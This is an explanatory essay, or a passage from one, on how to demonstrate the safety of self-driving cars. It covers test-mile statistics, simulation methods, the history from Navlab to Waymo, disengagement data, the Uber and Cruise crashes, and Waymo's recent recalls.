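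The second shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the output that at least two versions agree on. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers tend to find the same problems difficult. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Showing that a particular set of versions is independent enough would take as much testing as showing that the whole system is reliable.

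Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer with no other knowledge should believe after t₀ hours without a failure. Under their model of complete ignorance, the chance of surviving another t hours is

R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

So after 1,000 faultless hours, the chance of another 1,000 is one half. An observer who wants even odds of a billion more faultless hours must first see a billion, unless they have another strong reason to trust the system.

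Such reasons can shorten road tests considerably. Zhao and colleagues start from a limited belief, such as 90% confidence that the car has met its design target, and assume the most pessimistic set of probabilities consistent with it. Suppose the target is a car 100 times as safe as human drivers. By their formula, an assessor who is 90% confident before road testing that the car meets this target needs about 69 million miles without a death to become 95% sure that it is at least as safe as a human driver. One who starts at 50% needs about 273 million miles, almost the same as RAND's figure, and one who starts at 10% needs about 476 million.

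The 90% is hard to justify. If a development method has succeeded in all n of its previous uses, Littlewood and Strigini estimate the chance that it will succeed again as (n + 1)/(n + 2), so reaching 90% takes eight successes in a row. Few makers of driverless cars could point to eight comparable projects. A simple backup system, such as one that only brings the car to a safe stop, may be a better source of confidence, because engineers can check its design more thoroughly than that of a neural network.

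*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) argues that the limit on what anyone can prove about software depends on the system, the evidence and the budget. A few lines of code in a nuclear plant's protection system, for example, are a very different case from air traffic control. People sometimes cite the 1993 papers for a fixed limit, but the 2011 paper rejects that reading.

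### What an update does to earlier miles

All these calculations assume that the car and its surroundings stay the same. Koopman (2025), in the same mailing-list discussion, objects that every software update, perhaps weekly, and every change in where the cars drive could invalidate earlier experience. Chambers goes further, arguing that changing any line of code or neural network parameter voids claims based on past operating hours. He cites Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, where one faulty firewall rule caused a worldwide outage in July 2019.

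Suppose a fleet drives five million miles a week and gets new software every Monday. If miles driven on earlier versions didn't count as evidence, a week without deaths would only show, by the rule of three, that the current version causes fewer than 60 deaths per 100 million miles, a limit about 55 times the human rate.

Chambers's rule is too strict, since most updates don't change most of a car's behaviour. But if each weekly update has a 1% chance of introducing a serious fault, there is a 41% chance that at least one will do so within a year.

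Miles driven by an old version can count toward a new one if the assessor can defend an assumption that connects the two. Zhao and colleagues suggest that an unchanged backup system might keep the overall failure rate roughly constant while the main software changes. They caution that new main software makes different mistakes, which the backup may handle less well. The assessor could instead assume that the new version is no worse than the old one, or that a new city is no more demanding, but would then need separate evidence, such as a comparison of both versions in the same situations.

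*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes later work along these lines, including a method for releasing cars in stages. A small fleet limits the harm while there is little evidence of safety, and each period of safe driving justifies a somewhat larger fleet. With this method, part of the proof that the cars are safe comes after deployment.

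### How high the human standard is

In *Humans are very reliable agents* (2022), Vance estimated how reliably people drive. If drivers make 100 decisions per mile and have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, they make one fatal error per ten billion decisions, which is ten nines of reliability (99.99999999%). By comparison, the best models at reading handwritten digits reached about 99.9%, and the AI safety group Redwood Research had reached about 99.997% with its text generation models.

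Vance's explanation is that machine-learning benchmarks measure average-case performance, or how often a model is right on typical examples. Driving depends on worst-case performance, because one disastrous mistake in a rare situation can outweigh millions of good decisions. The digit benchmark has 10,000 test images, some of them ambiguous. By the rule of three, even a perfect score would only show an error rate below 3 in 10,000.

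The figure of ten nines depends on the unit of exposure, and 100 decisions per mile is a guess. Several readers objected to treating each decision as a matter of life and death. One said that drivers make far more than 100 decisions per mile and can easily correct most bad ones with another. Another recalled reading that pilots make an error about every six minutes but have time to notice and fix it.

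This objection lowers the reliability a machine would need at each step. A driver who makes a mistake once in 10,000 decisions, and then has three separate chances to correct it, each with a 99% success rate, also ends up with one fatal error in ten billion. No single step has to be more than 99.99% reliable. But the three chances have to be independent, as with Butler and Finelli's voting programs. A car that mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow may make the same mistake in every camera frame until it hits the pedestrian.

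Other readers gave part of the credit to engineers. A century of work on roads and vehicles has made human mistakes less common and less deadly. Jobs of all kinds have also adapted to the errors people tend to make, so a machine doing the same job faces hazards that nobody designed around. One reader gave the example of steering with a joystick, which was more precise than a wheel in tests but led to more crashes, because drivers could too easily make an extreme movement by accident. These objections weaken Vance's claim about human ability, but a driverless car still has to share those roads and match their death rate.

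That rate also changes over time. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, which Kalra and Paddock attribute largely to better vehicles. It also includes drunk drivers, and alcohol played a part in 41% of fatal crashes. If drunk drivers cover few of the miles, leaving out those deaths would lower the benchmark to about 0.64 and raise RAND's figure of 275 million test miles to about 466 million. The overall average is a fair benchmark for replacing all drivers, but a robotaxi that replaces a sober taxi driver should meet the stricter one. Koopman warns that companies have an incentive to choose whichever baseline makes them look best, for instance by comparing driving in easy conditions with an average that includes hard ones.

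### Smaller crashes and simulated miles

Counting less severe crashes is the simplest way to reduce the miles of testing needed. American drivers have about 174 reported crashes and 71 reported injuries for every death, so evidence on crashes and injuries accumulates much faster. But using that evidence to draw conclusions about deaths assumes that the ratios are similar for self-driving cars. A car that rarely bumps into anything at low speed could still have a rare fault that causes it to hit a stationary lorry on a motorway. Human crashes also often go unreported, which makes the human record look better than it is.

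Disengagements, in which a test driver takes over, are more frequent still. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, compared a leading developer's 20 disengagements per million miles with American drivers' 1.9 crashes per million miles. They concluded that the self-driving cars were more than ten times less safe. This comparison treats every takeover as a crash that the driver prevented, although many may have been precautions. Zhao and colleagues think disengagement trends are useful for planning but unsuitable for safety claims.

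Engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without an intervention, usually by simulation, because a safe outcome afterwards does not show that the intervention was necessary. Salako and Muhammad add that records need enough detail to distinguish a monitor's false alarms from the dangers it missed. If the records show only that the monitor failed, even an assessor who tries to be cautious may be dangerously optimistic.

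Simulation can supply far more miles than roads can. By 2020 Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles and driven just over 20 million. Simulation saves the most time for systems that act rarely. Butler and Finelli calculated that if each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives one input a month could be tested for the equivalent of ten billion hours of use in 16 days, while one that receives ten inputs a second would need over a million years. Cars are much closer to the second case, although many computers can now run tests in parallel. Littlewood and Strigini accept that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible, but then the main doubt is whether the simulator and its method of judging success are correct.

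### Looking for danger on purpose

Most simulated miles are as uneventful as real ones, so engineers try to spend more of them on dangerous situations. In importance sampling, they simulate these situations more often than they really occur, then correct the results for the difference. If cyclists swerve in front of the car in one of every 10,000 real scenarios, the simulator might include them in half of its scenarios and count each resulting crash as 1/5,000 of a crash. The corrected average is still right and takes far fewer runs to estimate.

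This becomes difficult when a scenario has many parts. If the odds are changed for the weather, the road and each nearby vehicle, each run's weight is the product of many corrections, and a few runs with enormous weights may dominate the result. Liu and Feng warn that the random error can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

*Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) calls the wider problem the "curse of rarity". Safety-critical events are so infrequent, in surroundings with so many variables, that most data contain almost no information about them. This affects training as well as testing. A neural network learns by estimating, from batches of data, which way to adjust its parameters. If only one example in a million involves danger, and the rest contribute only noise to the estimate, the estimate's variance is at least a million times what it would be using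 the dangerous examples alone. Liu and Feng prove this under simplifying assumptions. They describe the growth as exponential because they measure rarity on a logarithmic scale. On an ordinary scale, the variance grows in proportion to how rare the events are.

Liu and Feng argue that the real difficulty is that dangerous events are rare, whether or not their distribution has a long tail. That is correct for measuring a failure rate, since a single kind of fatal crash that happens once in 100 million miles is as hard to count as a thousand kinds that together happen that often. But the number of kinds still matters for repairing faults one at a time. The problem also gets worse as cars improve, because a safer car produces fewer dangerous events to learn from. Liu and Feng propose training on more data from rare events, building models that generalise better from few examples, and preventing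 dangerous situations through defensive driving or roadside sensors.

In *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) tried accelerated testing on a real product, Comma AI's highway driver-assistance system OpenPilot, by connecting it to a driving simulator. They treated the software as a black box and scored each simulated drive with a single number for how dangerous it had been, such as the shortest time to a collision.

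Their method, called adaptive multilevel splitting, approaches rare failures in stages:

1. Generate a set of random scenarios from a model of normal highway traffic.
2. Run them all and discard the safest fraction.
3. Replace those with copies of the more dangerous scenarios, and alter the copies at random in a way that respects how likely each situation is in normal traffic.
4. Repeat until the scenarios reach the level of danger that counts as a failure.

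Splitting estimates the failure probability by multiplying the fractions of simulation runs that get through each stage. It turns a one-in-10,000 event, for example, into four stages that each have a one-in-ten chance, which is easy to measure. Ordinary random simulation would need about 100 million runs to estimate a one-in-a-million event to within 10%. With splitting, the error grows only logarithmically as the event gets rarer.

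Norden and colleagues estimated that OpenPilot failed about once every 1,250 miles, using around a hundredth as many simulations as the standard method needed. This rate is for the software alone, but on real roads a human driver supervises it. The rate is also about 80,000 times the human rate of fatal crashes, so the experiment did not test the method at failure rates as low as a driverless car requires.

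A similar speed-up at that level would reduce RAND's 275 million miles to fewer than three million simulated ones. The estimate would then depend on how well the traffic model represents rare behaviour. Splitting can find only unlikely combinations of things already in the simulator, so it would miss a hazard that nobody had put there, such as Koopman's construction worker turning a stop sign on a loose pole.

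## Self-driving from the first demonstrations to cars without a driver

A car steered itself across most of the United States in 1995, but the public could not hail a car with nobody at the wheel until 2020. Engineers spent some of those 25 years making the cars more reliable, but for much of the rest hardly anyone funded the work.

### Motorway driving, 1986 to 1995

Carnegie Mellon University's first self-driving vehicle, the 1986 Navlab, was a van full of computers that eventually reached about 20 miles per hour. In 1989 the university road-tested ALVINN, a neural network that learned to steer from human driving. Roos, writing for History.com, describes the test vehicle as a converted army ambulance. ALVINN's creator, Dean Pomerleau, decided in late 1994 that it had gone as far as it could. Within months he had replaced it with RALPH, a program that found the road ahead from lane markings,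 kerbs, oil spots and ruts in snow.

Pomerleau and a doctoral student, Todd Jochem, took RALPH from Pittsburgh to San Diego in July 1995. Jochem says in a memoir in *Back to the Future* (Crowe, 2015) that RALPH steered their minivan for 2,797 of the 2,849 miles, or 98.2%, with hardware and software that cost under $20,000. A person controlled the speed. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Look, Ma, No Hands* (2015), the researchers had to take the wheel on new asphalt without lane markings, and when low sun or shadows caused problems for the camera.

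In Germany, Ernst Dickmanns's group at the Bundeswehr University Munich was automating speed as well as steering. *Contributions to Visual Autonomous Driving* (Dickmanns, 2015) describes how two Mercedes saloons drove more than 1,000 km on motorways around Paris in 1994, at up to 130 km/h in ordinary three-lane traffic. The cars tracked the vehicles around them and changed lanes after a safety driver agreed. They could do this only in favourable light and weather.

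A year later one of the cars drove from Munich to Odense in Denmark. It drove itself for more than 1,600 km, about 95% of the distance attempted, and its longest uninterrupted stretch was about 160 km. Roadworks caused many of the interruptions. German road crews paint temporary yellow lines over the permanent white ones, and the car's black-and-white cameras could not tell them apart. The system stopped steering and failed again whenever it restarted, so the driver had to steer until the roadworks ended.

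That was a single common fault, and a colour camera would largely fix it. *Long distance drive VaMP 1995*, the group's summary of the trip, raises a harder problem. It mainly concluded that the next system should be able to detect its own errors at every level, from finding edges in an image to choosing a manoeuvre. The 1995 car could disengage because someone was sitting at the wheel. That person also had to spot distant obstacles when the car was at its top speed of 180 km/h.

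The share of distance a car drives itself is a poor measure of how close it is to doing without a human driver. In 2015 a car from the parts supplier Delphi did 99% of its own driving over 3,400 miles from San Francisco to New York. The manual share had fallen from 1.8% for the 1995 minivan to 1%, or about a quarter of a nine in twenty years. This comparison understates the progress, because the minivan only steered, but the percentage can barely change even while the cars improve.

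### Desert races and a thousand miles in California

The American defence research agency DARPA revived the field with prize races. In March 2004 it set a 142-mile course through the Mojave Desert, and the best vehicle got a little over seven miles. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, led by Stanford University's. The best distance had grown more than tenfold in 19 months, so the first gains in reliability came quickly. Machine learning already helped a little. Stanford's vehicle used it to classify terrain, according to an interview that Waymo (2019) published.

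The desert course had no traffic, and DARPA gave the teams the route as a dense list of coordinates. The 2007 Urban Challenge added junctions, parking and other moving cars on about 60 miles of closed streets, but no pedestrians or cyclists. Six of the eleven finalists finished, and Carnegie Mellon won.

Google hired several of the leading racers in 2009. Dmitri Dolgov, one of the founding engineers, told the investment firm a16z that the team had about a dozen people. The team's first goal was for its cars to drive ten routes of 100 miles each without help, according to *Sacha Arnoud, Director of Engineering, Waymo*, a 2018 lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The routes included mountain roads with cliffs, toll bridges, busy highways and central San Francisco. The cars had completed all ten by 2010.

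A car with a 50% chance of finishing a 100-mile route fails about once every 144 miles, which is roughly two nines of reliability per mile. A team that can try again after a failed run doesn't need much more than that, but a taxi service does.

In October 2015, Steve Mahan, who is blind, rode alone on public roads through Austin in a Google prototype. The project, by then called Waymo, began regular driving without a safety driver in Chandler, Arizona, in November 2017. Its commercial service started in December 2018, mostly with safety drivers still on board. In October 2020, ten years after the project completed the ten routes, it opened fully driverless rides to the public around Phoenix.

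### What the engineers did in those ten years

In 2010 the cars had to recognise objects without deep learning, the now-dominant AI method of training many-layered neural networks. Arnoud, who ran Waymo's perception team, traces the change to a Google system that began reading house numbers in street photographs in 2012. A car has to do similar image recognition within a fraction of a second, including at night, and without relying on a connection to a data centre. Google researchers first made deep learning work within those limits around 2014, to detect pedestrians.

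A driverless car has to predict what people will do next as well as recognise objects. Arnoud points out that many driver-assistance systems do well enough without this, by grouping moving objects into blocks and avoiding them. If a slow cyclist is riding in the lane to the driverless car's right and another car is coming up behind the cyclist, that car may swerve into the driverless car's lane. The driverless car must decide beforehand whether to slow down or pull ahead.

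Detailed maps made both tasks easier. Waymo records the layout of roads and junctions in advance, so the onboard computer can focus on what has changed. The cars combine sensors with different strengths. Lidar measures distance well by timing reflected laser pulses, but it reveals less about what an object is than cameras do, which capture detail but judge distance poorly. The cars also needed spare hardware. Waymo's 2017 safety report describes backup steering, braking and power, and a second computer that can bring the car to a safe stop.

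Simulation let the team look for faults without waiting for them to appear on the road. The equivalent of 25,000 virtual cars drove 2.5 billion miles in 2017, according to Arnoud's figures, which the consultant Chunka Mui summarises in Insurance Thought Leadership's *Driverless Cars and the '90-90 Rule'*. The team tested each new version of the software on old journeys and on altered copies in which another car appeared or a pedestrian stepped out. Waymo also staged rare situations in a 90-acre mock town on a former air force base and fed the results into the simulator.

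The company also narrowed the problem by starting in a small part of a Phoenix suburb with wide roads and little rain. In the fault model, staying out of snow removes every snow-related fault at once, without repairs. Those faults return when the service expands to snowy areas. In 2018, Arnoud still listed dense city centres, heavy rain, snow and fog as work to come.

Waymo has since moved to fewer, larger models. But Waymo (2026) warns against using a single network that turns camera images directly into steering, because engineers cannot easily see why it fails. It also describes adding an independent check on the system's decisions. Dickmanns's group asked for something similar in 1995.

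### "90% to go"

Arnoud said that "when you're 90% done, you still have 90% to go". He said the first 90% of the technology takes only 10% of the time, and the rest requires ten times the capability, ten times the team, and sensors and testing ten times better.

The timing fits reasonably well. Completing the ten routes took between one and two years. If that was 10% of the total, the whole job would take 10 to 20 years and end between 2019 and 2029. Waymo opened its driverless service in 2020, though the end would be much later if the job is finished only when the cars can go almost anywhere.

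It is harder to tell how the effort needed for each nine changes, because Arnoud never said what the 90% measures. Suppose it means one nine, and that a driverless car needs eight. Mui takes Arnoud to mean that the remainder needs ten times the initial effort. Spread over the seven remaining nines, that means each nine takes about 9% more effort than the one before. But if the remainder needs ten times as many people working for nine times as long, that is 90 times the labour, and each nine takes about 1.7 times as much as the one before.

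Both readings are far from the tenfold rule Kelly heard from technologists. They are consistent with a last stretch that is long and gets somewhat harder, but the numbers are round and come from a variation on an old programmers' joke, so they can't support much more than that.

### Miles per disengagement

The only public figures that cover most of this period come from California. From 2014 to 2026, the state required companies testing self-driving cars to report their disengagements. The table shows Waymo's record, with each tenfold gain in distance between disengagements counted as one nine.

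| Reporting year | Miles per disengagement | Nines gained since the previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,250 | |
| 2016 | 5,100 | 0.61 |
| 2017 | 5,595 | 0.04 |
| 2018 | 11,017 | 0.29 |
| 2019 | 13,200 | 0.08 |
| 2020 | 29,945 | 0.36 |
| 2021 | 8,000 | −0.58 |
| 2022 | 17,000 | 0.33 |
| 2023 | 17,311 | 0.01 |
| 2025 | 19,234 | 0.05 (two years) |

The 2015 figure comes from WonderHowTo's *2016 Disengagement Reports Show Waymo Absolutely Crushing the Competition*. The 2016 and 2019 figures come from *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), and the 2017 and 2018 figures from Waymo (2019). The 2020 figure comes from The Robot Report, the 2023 figure from Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Mixed Messages on MaaS Market Readiness*, and the 2025 figure from Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*. The 2021 and 2022 figures are derived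 from Waymo's filings. Consumer Watchdog says only that 2024 was worse than 2025.

Waymo gained 1.2 nines over ten years, or about one every eight years. But it gained 1.4 in the first five years and lost 0.2 in the next five. If the fourfold gain of 2016 had continued each year, Waymo would have reached about 320,000 miles per disengagement by 2019, some 24 times the actual figure.

The flat second half is very misleading. The table leaves out Waymo's miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo (2023) announced the first million of these in February 2023 and had counted 271.3 million by June 2026. According to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), companies need not report disengagements from services they run under a deployment permit or from testing in other states. So once a car works well enough to carry the public in a district, its miles there can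 leave the data, while test drivers move on to places and software that still cause trouble. Waymo said in 2019 that it deliberately looked for difficult places and that new territory would bring new disengagements.

Companies also have room to judge which events count as disengagements, because the state's definition covers only failures of the technology and takeovers needed for safety. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) calls the result a messy statistic because teams report different things. In 2025 Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, reported 60,682 miles per disengagement, three times Waymo's figure, based on only 20 events. The state says the reports are not designed for comparing companies.

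Even an honestly reported count of driver interventions can fall without the car becoming safer. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* notes that drivers may intervene less as they come to trust a car, even if the car has not changed. Zhao and colleagues add that better software probably makes test drivers worse at stepping in when they need to. A falling count could therefore mean safer software, a less attentive driver, or both.

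California has now dropped the measure. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announces rules for collecting data on system failures, stranded vehicles and hard braking instead.

### Fitting growth curves

Several groups of statisticians have fitted reliability growth curves to these reports. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applied eight models to 528 Waymo disengagements over 51 months. Most of the models were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic. After correction for their past errors, the models gave a median of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement. If disengagements occur at random, the median is 69% of the average, so the average would be about 10,000 to 11,500 miles, close to what Waymo reported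 for 2018.

Such a forecast cannot prove that a car is safe, because if an update makes the car much worse, the forecast will not reflect that until the next failure.

*Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021) used exact disengagement dates from December 2017 to November 2019. In its best-fitting simple models, Waymo's rate fell from nearly 0.1 to about 0.05 disengagements per thousand miles, while the rate for Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, fell from 0.2 to about 0.05. Zoox's rate stayed at about 0.6. The rate for Pony AI, a Chinese-American company, appeared to fall from 10 to 0.1, but all its early disengagements came from two cars that had barely been driven.

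The comparison of models bears directly on whether the later nines are harder. In the Gompertz model, the disengagement rate eventually falls exponentially over time, as it would if the remaining faults were all about equally common. In the Musa–Okumoto model, it falls roughly as 1/t, as it would if there were still many rarer faults to find. On Waymo's data, the two models scored almost the same on a standard measure that balances fit against complexity, where lower is better: 2,769.70 for Gompertz and 2,769.78 for Musa–Okumoto. Two years of data, covering 2.7 million miles and 224 disengagements, were not enough to tell whether the next nine would come easily or take ten times as long as the last.

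A flexible curve with no fixed shape scored about 13 points better than either, which suggests that Waymo's rate rose and fell in ways that no smooth growth model captures. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) questions whether Waymo's rate improved at all. It reports a simpler monthly analysis of the same files, in which Waymo's counts varied about twice as much as chance alone would explain. After allowing for this extra variation, the best estimate is that the rate fell 40% over the two years, but the 95% range runs from a 71% fall to a 28% rise. The improvement at Cruise and Pony AI was still clear after the same correction.

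### Two programmes that did not survive a crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software repeatedly changed its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and something else. Each time, it discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it could not work out that she was crossing the car's path. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians outside crossings.

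The protections around the software failed too. Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while the automated system was in control, and added a one-second delay before hard braking to avoid false alarms. The safety driver was looking at a phone, and the board named that distraction as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber's risk assessment and supervision of its drivers.

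Human drivers would have had only a 2% or 3% chance of a fatal crash in the few million miles that Uber's fleet had driven. Uber's cars were also struggling to average 13 miles between interventions, according to internal documents obtained by *The New York Times*, while Waymo reported 5,595. Uber stopped road tests for nine months and sold the programme in 2020.

Cruise reported only nine disengagements in 2022, one per 96,000 miles, and again had a lower rate than Waymo in 2023. But on 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled over towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet.

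Engineers hired to investigate found that the car had mistaken the collision for a side impact and so tried to move out of traffic. An attentive human would have known to stay put. This fallback maneuver caused the harm, in a situation so unusual that miles per disengagement could hardly have revealed the risk.

Cruise issued a software recall for this behaviour within weeks. The bigger problem was that California suspended the company's driverless permits and accused it of withholding the part of the video that showed the dragging. Cruise commissioned a review from a law firm, which blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. NBC Bay Area reports a $112,500 penalty for withholding information. General Motors, which had put more than $10 billion into Cruise, ended the robotaxi programme in December 2024.

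The wider field also shrank. Test mileage in California halved in the year after the suspension, and nine companies gave up testing there, according to the California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025). Cities of the Future's *Waymo and Zoox Lead the Way in AV Testing* attributes part of the fall to companies moving from tests to robotaxi services.

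### How much of the delay was about reliability?

Very little of the time between 1995 and 2009 went into making self-driving cars more reliable on public roads. Daimler lost interest in Dickmanns's work and cut its funding, according to Roos. Jochem recalls that the American trip had no real sponsor and that he and Pomerleau sold T-shirts to pay for food and hotels. Afterwards they founded a company that sold lane-departure warnings, a product that can be far less reliable than a self-driving car and still be useful. Computers were also a limit, and Dickmanns's vision system cost more than the car that carried it. Counting from 1986 or 1995 therefore exaggerates how long the last stretch takes.

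Google's project is a better test because it had steady funding from 2009. Regulation can explain little of its delay in Phoenix, since Arizona let Waymo remove the safety driver in 2017, almost three years before the company opened driverless rides to everyone. The pandemic accounts for at most seven months of that gap, from March 2020, when Waymo suspended its service, to October. Business choices also played a part. Around 2013 Google tested a motorway-only system on its employees, saw that they stopped watching the road, and dropped it in favour of a car that needed no driver. That choice was partly about reliability too, because people had found it hard to supervise a system that works nearly all the time. Google and then Waymo needed most of the ten years between the Californian routes and the public service to make the cars good enough.

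Rules mattered more in California, which did not allow testing without a driver until 2018 and approved paid driverless rides later. Its 2026 regulations require 50,000 test miles at each stage before a company can offer a service with ordinary cars. At its 2025 rate of testing, Waymo would drive that far in less than six days, while Nuro, a much smaller company, would take about four months.

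## The failures that remain in large driverless services

Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Yet between December 2025 and November 2026 the company recalled them for driving past stopped school buses, for entering flooded roads and, twice, for entering closed freeway lanes. Few of these errors led to a collision, so they hardly appear in the crash statistics.

### Waymo's record against human drivers

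Waymo compares the crashes in its 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 with those that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Its published percentages and differences imply roughly these counts:

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers, same distance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
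| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Injury, two vehicles at a junction | 15 | 404 | 96% |
| Injury, one vehicle hits another from behind | 88 | 169 | 48% |

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, and human drivers' crashes from police records for the counties where it operates. It includes crashes regardless of who caused them or which vehicle the injured person was in. It leaves out freeways because its cars have driven too few miles on them to compare. It also gives more weight to human crashes in the districts where its cars drive most, since busy districts are more dangerous.

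Waymo raises the injury crash rate for human drivers because people don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that correction, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag crashes, which also fall by 82%, so the result doesn't depend much on adjusting for unreported crashes.

The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They discarded 78% as too minor, which left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts the reduction for injury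 crashes alone at 81%, almost exactly Waymo's own figure.

The results for individual cities agree less well. IIHS found 35% fewer crashes in San Francisco, where Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. IIHS also counted less serious crashes, and it compared Waymo's cars with drivers across the whole urban area, including Oakland, without weighting the figures towards dense streets. That comparison probably understates how well the cars do in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than the human rate, but that figure is based on very few crashes.

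Nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes are rear-end collisions, and the Waymo is seldom the car behind, so better software can prevent only some of them. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often.

Part of the advantage comes from cars driving empty, which leaves fewer people to be hurt. Nobody was in the Waymo in 31 of the 64 crashes. Waymo responds that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes in which they deployed fell just as much.

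Two gaps in Waymo's data matter more. Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough to compare deaths separately, as expected from the RAND figures on test mileage. Its totals also combine many software versions, so they can fail to show that an update made the cars worse at one task.

### School buses

All 50 US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In September 2025, Waymo's cars began driving on too early after stopping for these buses. Waymo's recall notice, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025), traces this to a software release dated 20 August.

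The cars already had a feature that kept them from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. The new release changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. As a result, the software sometimes treated a car that was correctly waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and moved the car to clear the road. The update introduced this fault across the whole fleet at once.

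Engineers found the cause in October and put a fix in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 police citations and no collisions. In a letter in NHTSA's investigation file, the Austin school district listed 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. In one, a car passed a bus while a pupil was still in the road. Five of the violations came after Waymo had written on 5 November that updates were in place, though the rollout did not finish until 17 November.

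The district asked Waymo to stop operating while children travelled to and from school. The company refused, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025) that the updates had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses.

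In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the school bus incidents it knew of had happened after the fix, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The regulator wants to know whether the fix was inadequate and what caused the later incidents. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Schools were closed for part of that time, so the lack of citations is weaker evidence of improvement than it seems.

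Peña could still have been right about human drivers, who often pass school buses. But that doesn't solve the problem for a school district that has reported the cars doing the same for months. Koopman cites a Wired report about a district that tried unsuccessfully to help train the cars to stop for its buses.

### Floods and a power cut

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down but still drove in. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles and describes only an interim remedy. Waymo changed its maps and weather rules to keep the cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood, while it developed software to handle floodwater.

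That kind of remedy works quickly, but it reduces service. In May Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped in the streets, blocking junctions and adding to the traffic jams. The company later explained that its cars can treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote helper to confirm. That is a fairly cautious choice for a single car, but so many cars asked at once that the answers came late.

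### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering the public driverless freeway rides in November 2025, in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, said at a press event shortly before the launch that freeway driving is "very easy to learn but very hard to master" (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). Most freeway miles are simple because there are no cyclists and few junctions, but cars must also handle occasional roadworks and police operations at high speed.

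NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the failures of the following spring. On 11 April a Waymo in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks. Five more did the same on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars dealt with planned closures. Then on 18 May seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes where construction was under way. One passenger told CBS News that the car sped up despite the signs and lights.

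Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and in June it recalled 3,871 vehicles. According to the filing, the cars had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding some other hazard. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also arranged for remote helpers to do more if a car entered one. Cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, and Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides after California DMV says the robotaxis* dates the service's return to July.

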